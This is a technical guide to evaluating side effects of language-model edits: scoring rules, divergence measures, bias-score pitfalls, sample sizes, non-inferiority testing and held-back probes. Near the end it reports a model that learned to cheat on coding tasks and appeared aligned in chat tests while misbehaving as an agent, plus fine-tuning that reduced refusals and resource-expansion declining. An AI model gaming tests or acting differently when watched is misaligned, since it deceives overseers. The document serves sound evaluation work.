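A probe consists of inputs and a scoring rule, and the same inputs can reveal serious damage under one rule but none under another. After the ten factual edits that Pope and colleagues studied, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" barely changed, but the models' full answers to the same statements differed in dozens of ways. The table lists the main scoring rules to choose from.

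| Measure | What it registers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against a fixed answer | Wrong answers | Shifts that leave the scored answer ahead, and faults in wording or explanation |
| Loss on existing text | Lower probability for text that people wrote | Changes that cancel in the average, and rejection of whole passages |
| Divergence from the unedited model | Any shift in next-token probabilities | Whether the shift does harm, and how small shifts build up over a long answer |
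| Properties of generated text, such as refusals or mentions of a group | Visible changes in behavior | Rare behavior, and anything the evaluator doesn't count |
| Human judgment | Whether an answer serves the person who asked | Small or rare changes, and errors the raters can't recognize |

### Accuracy against a fixed answer

Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it depends on an answer chosen by whoever made the dataset. Liu and colleagues tested how well such answers match what a model knew before any edit. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from each of two datasets used to measure the specificity of factual edits, and had a second model judge the replies. The replies agreed with the dataset's answer for 51% of questions from MCF, a version of CounterFact, and 33% of those from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset.

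A model could pass a test of knowledge it never had, but that test can't detect whether an edit removed the knowledge. On the MCF questions where the model's own reply disagreed with the dataset, it still got 81.2% on CounterFact's comparison score, which checks only whether the original answer is more probable than the new one.

Exact matching has the opposite problem. Of the model's replies to ZsRE questions that were right in substance, only 0.5% matched the dataset's wording. A model that answers "MIT" is marked wrong if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

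An evaluator can fix the first problem by keeping only questions that the unedited model answers correctly, and the second by accepting equivalent wordings. Neither fix helps detect a shift in probabilities that leaves the scored answer more likely than the alternative. Suppose the unedited model gives the original answer a probability of 0.40 and the new answer 0.01, and the edited model gives them 0.05 and 0.02. The original answer has lost most of its probability, but the comparison still counts as a success because the original answer remains more likely than the new one.

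### Weakening the protection against side effects

To measure how much this matters, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 factual edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch. MEMIT's λ setting controls how strongly it penalizes changes to the model's processing of other facts, so lowering λ weakens the protection against side effects. They tried five values of λ and compared several measures on questions about facts that should have stayed the same.

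They calculated KL divergence only at the end of each question, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. They also measured how often the edited and unedited models had the same most likely first token. The table shows the results on MCF.

| Protection, λ | KL divergence | Same first choice | Comparison score | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 100% | 89.3% | 21.3% |
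| 1,500,000 | 0.015 | 95.4% | 89.7% | 22.2% |
| 150,000 | 0.127 | 86.5% | 89.2% | 23.8% |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 0.431 | 76.8% | 87.7% | 23.4% |
| 1,500 | 0.539 | 74.3% | 87.2% | 23.1% |
| 150 | 0.552 | 74.1% | 87.1% | 23.0% |

KL divergence rose from 0.015 to 0.552, about 37-fold, while the comparison score fell from 89.7% to 87.1%. At the usual setting, the model's first choice had changed on 23% of the questions, but the comparison score had fallen by only 1.6 points. Exact matching was misleading, because every edited model scored higher than the unedited one.

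The comparison score ranked the five settings correctly, but the differences in this experiment were so small that a developer could easily dismiss them. The size of the differences also depends on the model. Over the same five settings, the score fell by 9.4 points on GPT2-XL and by 17 points on Qwen2.5-7B, a drop few developers would overlook.

### Ranking ten editing methods

Liu and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranks editing methods consistently across datasets, because a method that protects other facts well on one dataset should usually do so on another. They applied ten methods to the same model on both datasets. In the table, "edits that worked" is the success rate on MCF, and "token accuracy" is the share of tokens in the ZsRE answer that the model predicts correctly given the answer's earlier tokens. The unedited model's token accuracy was 38.6%.

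| Method | Edits that worked | Same first choice, MCF | Same first choice, ZsRE | KL, MCF | KL, ZsRE | Token accuracy, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 18.0% | 97.7% | 53.1% | 0.09 | 1.75 | 39.3% |
| RECT | 96.8% | 76.9% | 46.6% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 43.3% |
| PRUNE | 97.5% | 76.8% | 46.2% | 0.43 | 0.59 | 43.3% |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 76.8% | 46.0% | 0.43 | 0.59 | 43.3% |
| NAMET | 97.4% | 76.8% | 44.1% | 0.43 | 0.61 | 43.7% |
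| EMMET | 99.8% | 74.4% | 42.7% | 0.54 | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 71.2% | 32.6% | 0.63 | 0.92 | 45.3% |
| AdaEdit | 99.0% | 62.4% | 13.8% | 1.09 | 2.19 | 48.0% |
| PMET | 99.2% | 61.2% | 13.1% | 1.15 | 2.29 | 47.8% |
| RLEdit | 57.8% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 5.62 | 3.51 | 36.7% |

Ranking the methods by the share of unchanged first choices gave almost the same order on both datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). The correlation was 0.75 for KL divergence, mainly because WISE fell from first place to seventh, and 0.28 for exact matching.

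Liu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.09 for the remaining standard score, but this overstates the inconsistency because it compares two different measures, which could easily disagree even if each were reliable. They had to use the comparison score on MCF and token accuracy on ZsRE, since ZsRE has no false answers to compare.

WISE disturbed MCF least, but comparing it with the other methods is unfair because only 18.0% of its edits worked, and the unedited model already gave the new answer 7.6% of the time.

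The token accuracies suggest that divergence can include changes that aren't damage. AdaEdit and PMET had the highest token accuracy on ZsRE, well above the unedited model's, but they were among the three worst methods by KL. Their exact-match scores also rose, from 0.2% to about 10%. Thousands of edits in a question-and-answer format may have taught the model to give the bare answer instead of a sentence, which would greatly change the first token without destroying any knowledge.

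Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring only the first token of an answer misses longer-range effects and other valid continuations. They also acknowledge that the strength of the protection doesn't fully determine how much other knowledge survives, so it is an imperfect standard for judging the measures. Because λ limits the size of the change inside the model and divergence measures the size of the change in its output, their close agreement shows that divergence is sensitive, but not that it measures harm. Later researchers have adopted the measures anyway. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), for example, reports them alongside the standard scores.

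### Why a small rise in loss proves little

Loss can be measured on any text, without an answer key. This suits dialect probes, which can use text written by speakers of the dialect. But loss is averaged over tokens, so improvements on some tokens can cancel out declines on others. Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/4 each, and an edit changes these to 1/2 and 1/8. The average loss is 1.39 nats both before and after the edit.

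In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found signs of this cancellation in models compressed to save memory. The compressed models' log-probabilities looked like the original models' with symmetric noise added, which leaves perplexity unchanged however large the noise is. An evaluator can partly guard against cancellation by also reporting how many texts in a probe became much harder to predict.

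Output filters expose another weakness. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit on how much a filter can raise the loss, and the limit is low even for a very unfair filter. Their proof covers a filter that generates a whole text, accepts or rejects it, and tries again after a rejection. If *a*(*x*) is the probability that the filter accepts text *x*, the filtered model produces *x* with probability

*P*(*x*) × *a*(*x*) / *Z*

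where *P*(*x*) is the unedited model's probability and *Z* is the average acceptance rate over everything the model generates. Let *e* be the lowest acceptance probability that the filter gives any text. Since *a*(*x*) is at least *e* and *Z* is at most 1, the new probability is at least *e* × *P*(*x*). Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens, *n*, shows that the loss per token rises by at most

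−ln(*e*) / *n*

Welbl and colleagues call *e* the minimum acceptance rate, which is easy to confuse with the share of all outputs that the filter accepts. A filter can accept 95% of a model's outputs and still have an *e* of 0.01 if it accepts only one in a hundred of the outputs it flags.

For *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the limit is 4.605/100, or 0.046 nats per token, which raises perplexity by less than 5%. Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs are 100-token passages about actresses, and that the filter rejects 99% of these and accepts everything else. The model then almost stops writing about actresses, with such passages making up about 0.05% of its outputs, but its loss on them rises by less than 0.05 nats per token.

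Making the filter stricter hardly changes this. With *e* at one in 100 million, the filter almost never accepts a text it rates badly, yet the limit on a 100-token text is still only 0.18 nats. Welbl and colleagues also estimated the rise in loss for a filter that picks the least toxic of four outputs, and it was between 0.09 and 0.13 nats for every gender and ethnic group they tested. We can't conclude from these small, similar increases that the filter treats the groups fairly.

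The proof doesn't apply to edits that change individual next-token probabilities, which can raise the loss much further, as GeDi did. But Welbl and colleagues point out that a model that learned to imitate a filtered model perfectly would have the same small rise in loss and the same bias. So a large rise in loss is good evidence of damage, but a small rise is only weak evidence that there is none. Generating text and counting mentions can reveal damage that barely changes the loss. In the example, 10,000 outputs would include about 500 passages about actresses before filtering and about five after it.

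### Calculating differential damage

To find out whether an edit harms one kind of text more than another, an evaluator can compare the changes in log perplexity:

differential damage = ln(perplexity ratio on the first kind) − ln(perplexity ratio on the comparison kind)

Each ratio is the edited model's perplexity divided by the unedited model's. For PPLM, the 4.3-fold and 2.1-fold rises described earlier give ln(4.3) − ln(2.1), or about 0.72 nats per token.

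Logarithms matter because the two kinds of text often start from different perplexities. Suppose perplexity is 250 on AAE and 120 on WAE, and an edit doubles both. The raw increases are 250 and 120, which makes the edit look about twice as harmful to AAE. The log increases are equal, so the differential damage is zero.

The evaluator should report both changes and the difference between them, because the difference is also zero when an edit badly harms the model's performance on both kinds of text equally. Matched texts can also differ in length. If the AAE version of a message has 20 tokens and the WAE version has 16, the same rise in total loss looks smaller per token on the AAE version. Comparing the total loss on each message avoids this.

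The formula also has the weaknesses of loss. Suppose an unfair filter removes nearly all passages about actresses and leaves other passages alone. If this raises the loss on passages about actresses by 0.046 nats, the differential damage is still at most 0.046.

### Scores that combine two changes

Some scores mix the behavior that an edit targets with behavior it should leave alone. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2025) compares how steering against social bias affects pretrained and fine-tuned models. In the pretrained models, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes, and aggregate scores hid the difference.

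The researchers hypothesize that fine-tuning compresses a model's activations into fewer directions, so a steering vector affects unrelated behaviors too. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests an edit on a pretrained model should test it again on the fine-tuned version.

StereoSet, a common bias test, shows how an aggregate score can hide such a change. The model fills a blank with a stereotype, an anti-stereotype or an unrelated word. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives the test's combined score as the product of two quantities. The first is the share of choices that are stereotypes or anti-stereotypes. The second is 1 when the model picks stereotypes and anti-stereotypes equally often, and falls to 0 when it picks only one of the two.

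Suppose a model picks 60 stereotypes, 30 anti-stereotypes and 10 unrelated words, for a combined score of 0.60. If an edit stops it from picking unrelated words and changes nothing else, the score rises to 0.67. The edit appears to reduce bias, but the model still prefers stereotypes two to one.

The score can also improve when unrelated choices become more common. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used an unlearning method to reduce the share of stereotypes among Mistral-7B's choices from 60.8% to 42.5%, but the share of unrelated words, which made no sense, rose from 7.8% to 21.0%. The preference for stereotypes did weaken, and if the remaining choices were all anti-stereotypes, the combined score rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

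BBQ, another bias test, has a similar problem. Some of its questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct response is "unknown". Li, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Bias Scores* that the score on these questions is how often the model names a group anyway, multiplied by how strongly those answers lean toward the stereotype. A model that never names a group therefore gets a zero, the score for no bias.

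Steering Qwen2.5-7B away from stereotypes lowered its stereotype score in all 11 categories. For religion, the score fell only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072, while the share of questions where the model named a group fell from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing the score by that share gives the average lean toward stereotypes when the model did name a group, which rose from 0.089 to 0.148. Those answers were therefore more stereotyped after steering, though perhaps only because steering changed which questions the model answered.

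Naming a group less often is correct on those questions, but steering also made models say "unknown" when the text did contain the answer. On 1,500 such questions from six categories, it turned 20.8% of the responses into "unknown". Results varied by model, and steering hardly changed how often Llama-3.2-3B said "unknown". Evaluators should therefore report the parts of a combined score separately.

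### Does divergence flag harmless changes?

Divergence registers every change, including many that nobody minds. Suppose an unedited model starts its answers with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Certainly" 20% of the time, and an edit reverses those figures. The KL divergence at that token is 0.83. An edit that reversed the same figures for "safe" and "unsafe" in answers about combining two medicines would also score 0.83.

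*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) found the same limitation in compressed models. Across 28 compressed versions of a Qwen model, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores, with a rank correlation of −0.72. Among the 17 versions closest to the original, the correlation was zero, partly because the researchers chose the cutoff so that no significant correlation would remain. But in this group, KL still had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. KL therefore tracked how much these models had changed, but not whether they had become worse.

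Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives a more extreme example. Two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B produced the same KL divergence on school mathematics and changed nearly the same share of token choices, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

An evaluator should use the divergence between the original and edited models to decide where to look, and judge harm from the outputs. Both models can score thousands of texts without generating anything, and the evaluator can generate and read full answers where divergence is highest. The evaluator should also read answers for a random sample of all the texts, which gives a fair estimate of how common damage is and may reveal harm where divergence was low.

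### Which divergence, and how large is large?

KL gives great weight to a few tokens with very large shifts, which makes it awkward for comparing different kinds of text. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. For the swap of "Sure" and "Certainly", it is 0.6. Felicio compared the two measures on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The average total variation was close to the share of tokens where the model's first choice changed, with a typical ratio of 1.05.

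KL worked well for ranking compressed versions of one model on one set of texts. When Felicio compared results across different sets of texts, KL was lower for the version that had changed more choices in 8.1% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for total variation. Comparing divergence on AAE and WAE also means comparing across sets of texts, so an evaluator should report total variation or the share of changed first choices. Felicio didn't test fine-tuning and warns that the relationship between divergence and changed choices may not hold for it. Counting changed first choices directly avoids that uncertainty.

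There is no universal threshold for a harmful divergence. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), models kept their original accuracy on broad benchmarks while KL divergence stayed below 0.01. This result gives a sense of scale, but an average below 0.01 can include a large shift on a rare kind of text.

Some divergence also comes simply from disturbing the model. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) steered a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured a KL of 0.076 at one strength and 0.303 at double that. Random vectors of the same size produced 0.041 and 0.181, more than half as much. At the lower strength, MMLU accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, which was within the noise.

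Very small divergences may be rounding errors. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the KL functions in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. For formulas that compare simple distributions, more than 85% of 32-bit results were off by at least 1% when the true value was near 0.0000001. In 16-bit arithmetic, similar errors began at true values near 0.001, which is large enough to affect real evaluations. Some results were negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. Replacing them with zero, as is usually advised, only hides the problem.

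For next-token probabilities, the researchers calculate KL directly from the model's logits, the raw scores it turns into probabilities, using a rearranged formula and 64-bit arithmetic. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic after rounding the probabilities doesn't recover the lost information. A simple check is to compare the unedited model with itself, since the KL should be exactly zero.

### Generated text and human judgment

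Generated answers show the damage a user would see, including small shifts that build up over many tokens. Dutta and colleagues compared original and compressed models on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. Compressed models that had changed many of their benchmark answers wrote clearly worse responses, even though their benchmark accuracy was almost the same.

An automatic scorer that works on the unedited model's answers may fail on the edited model's. In the data-filtering study, the rank correlation between Perspective's toxicity scores and human ratings was 0.49 for the standard model, 0.30 for the model with the strictest data filter, and 0.17 when Welbl and colleagues added an output filter. One output from that last model advertised lessons in "double bass and a bassoon", and Perspective scored it 0.95. The correlation didn't fall for every edit, and with PPLM it was 0.59.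 Evaluators should therefore check a scorer against human ratings on outputs from both models.

Short outputs can also cause scoring errors. Welbl and colleagues note that stopping after 20 tokens can cut a word down to "ass", which a toxicity classifier may flag. In their main human evaluation, they used longer outputs and removed any incomplete sentence at the end of each one.

Human raters also disagree with one another. In that study, at least three people rated each output, and their agreement on toxicity was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A narrow question such as "Does this reply tell the tenant what to do about the heating?" should leave less room for disagreement than "Is this a good reply?" For an AAE probe, some of the raters should speak AAE, because others may not notice that the model has misunderstood the message.

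### Matching the measure to the probe

The best main measure depends on what would count as damage. For facts that should stay the same, the best main measure is accuracy on questions the unedited model gets right. The share of first choices that change is a more sensitive backup. For refusals, the evaluator should classify full answers, since a model can open with an apology and then comply.

For identity mentions, differential damage shows whether the model has become worse at predicting harmless text about a group, and counting mentions in generated text shows whether it has begun to avoid mentioning the group. An AAE probe needs both loss on tweets or messages written by AAE speakers and human ratings of the model's replies, because predicting a dialect and understanding a request in it are different abilities.

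Human judgment is the most expensive measure, so it should be reserved for probes where the other measures are inconclusive. If an edited model gets a plain factual question wrong, nobody needs to rate the answer. But when divergence is high on requests for wedding toasts that mention a gay brother, people need to read the toasts to tell whether the model has changed its style or begun to avoid the subject.

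## Setting sample sizes, checking the probes and deciding

Suppose a developer uses preference training to make a chat model write fewer toxic replies. A toxicity classifier scores two replies to each training prompt, and the training makes the less toxic one more likely. Before the edit, the model gives toxic replies to 6% of a set of provocative prompts, and the developer wants to reduce that to below 2%. The developer and all the results in this example are invented, but the test plan uses the methods already described.

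### A plan with eight probes

| Probe | Reason to include it | Comparison text | What counts as success | Largest acceptable drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in AAE | Toxicity classifiers often penalize AAE | The same requests in WAE | The reply answers the request | 5 points |
| Tasks that mention identity groups | Words such as "gay" raise toxicity scores | The same tasks without the identity word | The reply suits the task | 5 points |
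| Requests for help with harassment | Quoted abuse contains words the edit suppresses | Requests for help with a billing dispute | The reply is accurate and doesn't avoid the subject | 5 points |
| Sexual health questions | Some contain words that also appear in insults | Other health questions | The answer is correct | 5 points |
| Questions about reclaimed words | Classifiers often treat every use as a slur | Questions about other slang | The explanation is correct | 5 points |
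| Harmful requests with a jailbreak | Refusal is close to the target behavior | The same requests without a jailbreak | The model refuses | 3 points |
| Questions from a user who is mistaken | Other edits have made models more sycophantic | The same questions without the user's opinion | The answer is correct | 5 points |
| A random sample of user requests | The other probes may have missed something | None | The reply suits the request | 5 points |

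A drop of 5 points means five more failures in every 100 requests. No formula gives the right limit, so the developer should ask people who would bear the damage. The limit for AAE is the same as for ordinary requests, because a looser one would build unequal treatment into the plan. The limit for jailbreaks is tighter because a harmful answer can matter more than an unhelpful one.

Current official guidance supports writing such a plan first. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before testing. It also recommends checking automatic scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. In this plan, a language model scores most replies, and people score a sample from both the edited and unedited models. AAE speakers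 score the AAE sample.

The guidance mainly covers capability tests that use existing benchmarks and leaves out how to interpret the results. Evaluators looking for side effects therefore have to choose their own limits and decision rule.

### How many items a probe needs

A probe with too few items can easily miss real damage. Power is the probability of detecting a fall of a given size if it exists, and 80% is a common target. To detect a fall from 90% to 85% with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about 686 items per model if the two models answer different items.

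If both models answer the same items, the evaluator can ignore every item on which they both succeed or both fail. Suppose 7% of items turn from right to wrong and 2% turn from wrong to right. The net fall is still 5 points, but the evaluator now needs only about 280 items. The formula is

*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − δ²))² / δ²

where δ is the fall (0.05) and *d* is the share of items that change in either direction (0.09). The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

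The saving depends on *d*, the share of items that change. If 12.5% turned wrong and 7.5% turned right, the net fall would also be 5 points, but the evaluator would need about 626 items. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured *d* in 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals and found a median of 3.4% on one reasoning benchmark and 14.0% on MMLU. Difficulty was a poor guide to *d*, because answers changed less often on GPQA than on MMLU, which is easier. An evaluator should therefore estimate *d* from a small trial with an earlier version of the edit.

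*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact one-sided McNemar's test for analyzing the results. The test gives the probability that at least this many items would turn wrong if each changed item were equally likely to turn wrong or right. With 280 items at the rates above, about 20 turn wrong and six turn right. Under that assumption, the probability of a split at least that bad is 0.5%, which is strong evidence of damage.

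These calculations assume that the items are independent, but several wordings of one request are not. Kaplan tested models on six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, and the similarity among paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In the worst case, the 180 prompts gave only as much information as about 60 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, equivalent to losing almost nine-tenths of the sample. Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 jailbreak inputs have the same problem because they combine only 25 jailbreaks with 100 requests.

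The evaluator in our example should therefore write 500 different AAE requests rather than 100 requests in five wordings each. If some items are related, a simple remedy is to resample whole groups of related items when calculating the uncertainty.

Sampling more answers to each question helps only up to a point. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, even unlimited answers would leave it at about 6.6 points, because the choice of questions also adds error.

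That error matters whenever the evaluator wants to know about requests outside the probe. *New Report*, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) summarizes its 2026 guidance, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The second is more uncertain, but it is the relevant one here because AAE speakers will write requests that aren't in the probe.

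Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to change. They ran an unedited model ten times, with some randomness, on 12,032 exam questions. It was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of them. Removing these questions cut the test almost in half but kept 86% to 89% of the changes that two kinds of compression caused.

Trimming is risky when testing a narrow edit. A model may always write a good wedding toast for a gay brother before the edit and avoid the subject afterward. Trimming would remove the item that reveals this change. It also makes the percentage drop look larger, so the acceptable drop would need adjusting.

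Detecting rare failures takes much larger samples. Suppose the edited model never answers an AAE request with an insult in 300 trials. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.99³⁰⁰), so the result can't rule out a rate near 1%. In general, zero failures in *n* trials gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

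### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show safety

Suppose the evaluator tests only 100 AAE requests, and after the edit seven answers change from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. The one-sided McNemar test gives a probability of 9%, so the fall in accuracy isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. But the best estimate is a fall of 5 points, and the data are compatible with a fall of almost 10 points. The test failed to detect damage because the sample was small, and a developer who wanted a nonsignificant result could get one by testing even fewer requests.

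A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the drop is at least as large as the largest acceptable drop, called the margin, and the edit passes only if the data make that implausible. The evaluator calculates

upper limit = drop + 1.645 × √((*d* − drop²)/*n*)

and passes the edit if this limit is below the margin. An edit whose true drop equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing. With the 100 AAE requests, the upper limit is 9.9 points, so the edit fails a 5-point margin. A small sample now makes it harder to pass.

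*Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026) reports both kinds of test on a method that shortens users' messages before they reach a chatbot. An ordinary test found no significant difference in the quality of the replies (*p* = 0.21). A non-inferiority test, with the margin set in advance at 1 point on a 15-point scale, showed that any loss in quality was probably smaller than 1 point (*p* = 0.01). The two test statistics imply an estimated loss of about 0.35 points. The method would have failed with a margin of half a point, so a developer who chose the margin after seeing the results could have decided whether it passed.

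Developers rarely set a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none gave a margin in advance. In the larger set of comparisons, about 69% of the older results and 78% of the newer ones showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points, because the tests were too small. Singh proposes that developers declare a margin, run the paired test, report both the number of changed answers and the net difference, compare the sample size with the size required, and release the result for each item.

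The number of items for a non-inferiority test, if the edit does no damage, is

*n* = (1.645 + *z*)² × *d* / margin²

where *z* is 0.84 for 80% power. With *d* at 9% and a margin of 5 points, this gives about 223 items. Singh uses the same formula for a two-sided equivalence test, which also fails if the model has improved too much. For that test, the published item counts give only about 60% power when the true difference is zero, because a chance error in either direction can cause a failure.

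In our example, the edit has to pass all eight probes, so each probe needs more than 80% power. At 80%, a harmless edit would pass all eight only 17% of the time (0.8⁸) if the probes' errors are independent. For an 80% chance of passing all eight, each probe needs about 97% power. This raises *z* to 1.92 and the number of items to about 460 for a 5-point margin and 1,270 for the 3-point margin on jailbreaks. The developer rounds these up to 500 and 1,300.

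Even these numbers are optimistic because they apply only if the edit does no damage. If the edit lowers a score by 1 point, the distance to a 5-point margin is only 4 points, and reaching the same power takes about 710 items. A 3-point margin for every probe would protect users better but would take almost three times as many items as a 5-point margin.

### Many tests and false alarms

Running more tests finds more damage but also produces more false alarms. If an edit changes nothing, an evaluator who runs independent tests on 20 identity groups at the 5% level still has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting a significant result for at least one group.

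The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an evaluator flags. The evaluator sorts the tests' *p*-values from smallest to largest, where each *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the edit had no effect. For 20 tests and a 5% limit, the evaluator compares the *k*th *p*-value with 0.05 × *k*/20. The evaluator then finds the largest *p*-value that is at or below its threshold, and flags that result and every result with a smaller *p*-value.

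Splitting the 500 identity prompts among 20 groups would leave 25 per group, enough to detect only falls of about 17 points or more. Suppose the developer in our example instead measures loss on harmless text about each group. The four smallest of the 20 *p*-values are listed below, and the other 16 exceed 0.05.

| Rank | *p*-value | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | Yes |
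| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0100 | No |

Without a correction, the developer would flag four groups. Holm's correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, would flag only the first. Pope and colleagues used Benjamini-Hochberg at the 5% level to confirm the differences their search found. Benjamini-Hochberg is usually the better choice for finding side effects, because a false alarm leads to a follow-up test, while a missed problem may reach users. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes both corrections.

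A strict correction for multiple comparisons can hide uneven damage. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) tested whether compression harmed other languages more than English, using 40 comparisons of tasks and models. In one comparison, the score fell by 0.7 points in English and 2.7 in other languages, and the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero. After Holm's correction, the *p*-value was 0.068. This is too weak to prove unequal harm, but it is a good reason to test more text in those languages.

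Combining probes into one test can hide damage too. Kübler and colleagues ran six benchmarks on a published version of an eight-billion-parameter model whose weights had been compressed to 8 bits. A pooled test that counted every question equally showed no significant loss (*p* = 0.21). A test of the largest standardized drop on any one benchmark, adjusted for having picked the worst, showed a significant loss (*p* = 0.014). The damage from narrow edits is often confined to a few abilities, so the second kind of test suits them better.

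The release decision itself needs no correction. If the true drop on any probe equals or exceeds its margin, the edit has at most about a 5% chance of passing that probe, and so at most about a 5% chance of passing all eight. Requiring edits to pass every probe makes harmless edits fail more often, which the larger samples above were meant to prevent.

### Checking the probes before trusting them

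Even a probe with enough items can give misleading results if its scorer is unreliable or its prompts are too easy. Four checks can reveal most of these problems, and they require only copies of the model.

The simplest check is to run the unedited model twice. Kübler and colleagues found that repeating a test with the same model and settings changed 1.3% of its scored results, and that changing the hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. None of these runs showed a significant loss. Kaplan asked each of 40 versions of two models the same questions twice, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two cases, about as many as expected by chance. If a probe shows significant differences much more often than that, the evaluator has underestimated the noise. Kaplan also found that scores for one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the edited and unedited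 models should run on the same server.

The second check is whether the probe detects damage introduced on purpose. An easy way to do this is to replace 10% of the unedited model's replies to AAE requests with replies to other requests. If 90% of the original replies were successful, the score should fall by about 9 points. This tests the scorer and the statistics, but not whether the prompts would expose a damaged model. To test the prompts, the developer can train a copy of the model to ignore part of some AAE requests and see whether the probe detects the change. Pope and colleagues did a check of this kind when they recovered planted personas.

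The planted damage should be about as large as the margin, because a probe that detects a badly damaged model may still miss a drop of 5 points.

The third check is a sham edit. In our example, the developer repeats the preference training on the same pairs but picks the preferred reply in each pair at random. The procedure and the text are the same, but the training no longer favors less toxic replies. The probe results should hardly change.

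If probe scores do move after harmless fine-tuning, the probe isn't necessarily faulty. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on correct medical advice as a comparison for the harmful advice, and this weakened refusal in both. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell 19 points from its level before any fine-tuning, and the other model's fell 31 points with its reasoning switched off. Running the unedited model twice helps distinguish such effects from noise, because a noisy probe's scores would also differ between those two runs.

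A sham edit helps identify the cause of damage, but the release decision should compare the edited model with the unedited one. If the real edit and the sham both lower refusals by 19 points, the toxicity labels probably didn't cause the drop, but users still get a less safe model.

Finally, readings should usually grow with edit strength. Liu and colleagues used this standard to compare measures of factual edits. Kaplan varied the share of harmful advice in the training data and measured how often models declined to expand their own resources or reach. That rate fell steadily as the share rose when reasoning was off, but with reasoning on, the same models showed no detectable change until the share reached 90%.

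| Share of harmful advice | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

A flat line can therefore mean that the test conditions hide the damage. An evaluator who had tested only with reasoning on would have passed the model at 75%, and a customer who turned reasoning off to save money would have got a model that behaved very differently. If users can change such a setting, the probes should cover both options.

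Some real side effects don't grow steadily as the edit gets stronger. A model may behave normally up to a certain strength and then fail suddenly. An irregular pattern is therefore a reason to read the model's replies before discarding the probe.

### Keeping some probes from the developers

Once developers know the probes, they can adjust the edit until it passes. They might add AAE requests about landlords to the training data because the probe contains some, and leave the model just as bad at AAE requests about medicine. This can happen without any dishonesty, and choosing the best of several versions by their probe scores has a similar effect.

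Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model became misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Held-back probes should therefore differ from the known ones in more than wording. In our example, the developer's eight probes use single messages, so a separate team writes 500 multi-turn conversations in AAE on other subjects.

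The separate team should report only whether the edit passed, because detailed scores would help the developer tune against the probe. Even pass or fail results give the developer some information over repeated attempts, so the team should replace the items after a failure. It should also limit the number of attempts, because an edit that should fail can pass by chance even on fresh items. If five versions each have a true drop equal to the margin, and each has a 5% chance of passing on a fresh set of items, the chance that at least one passes is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

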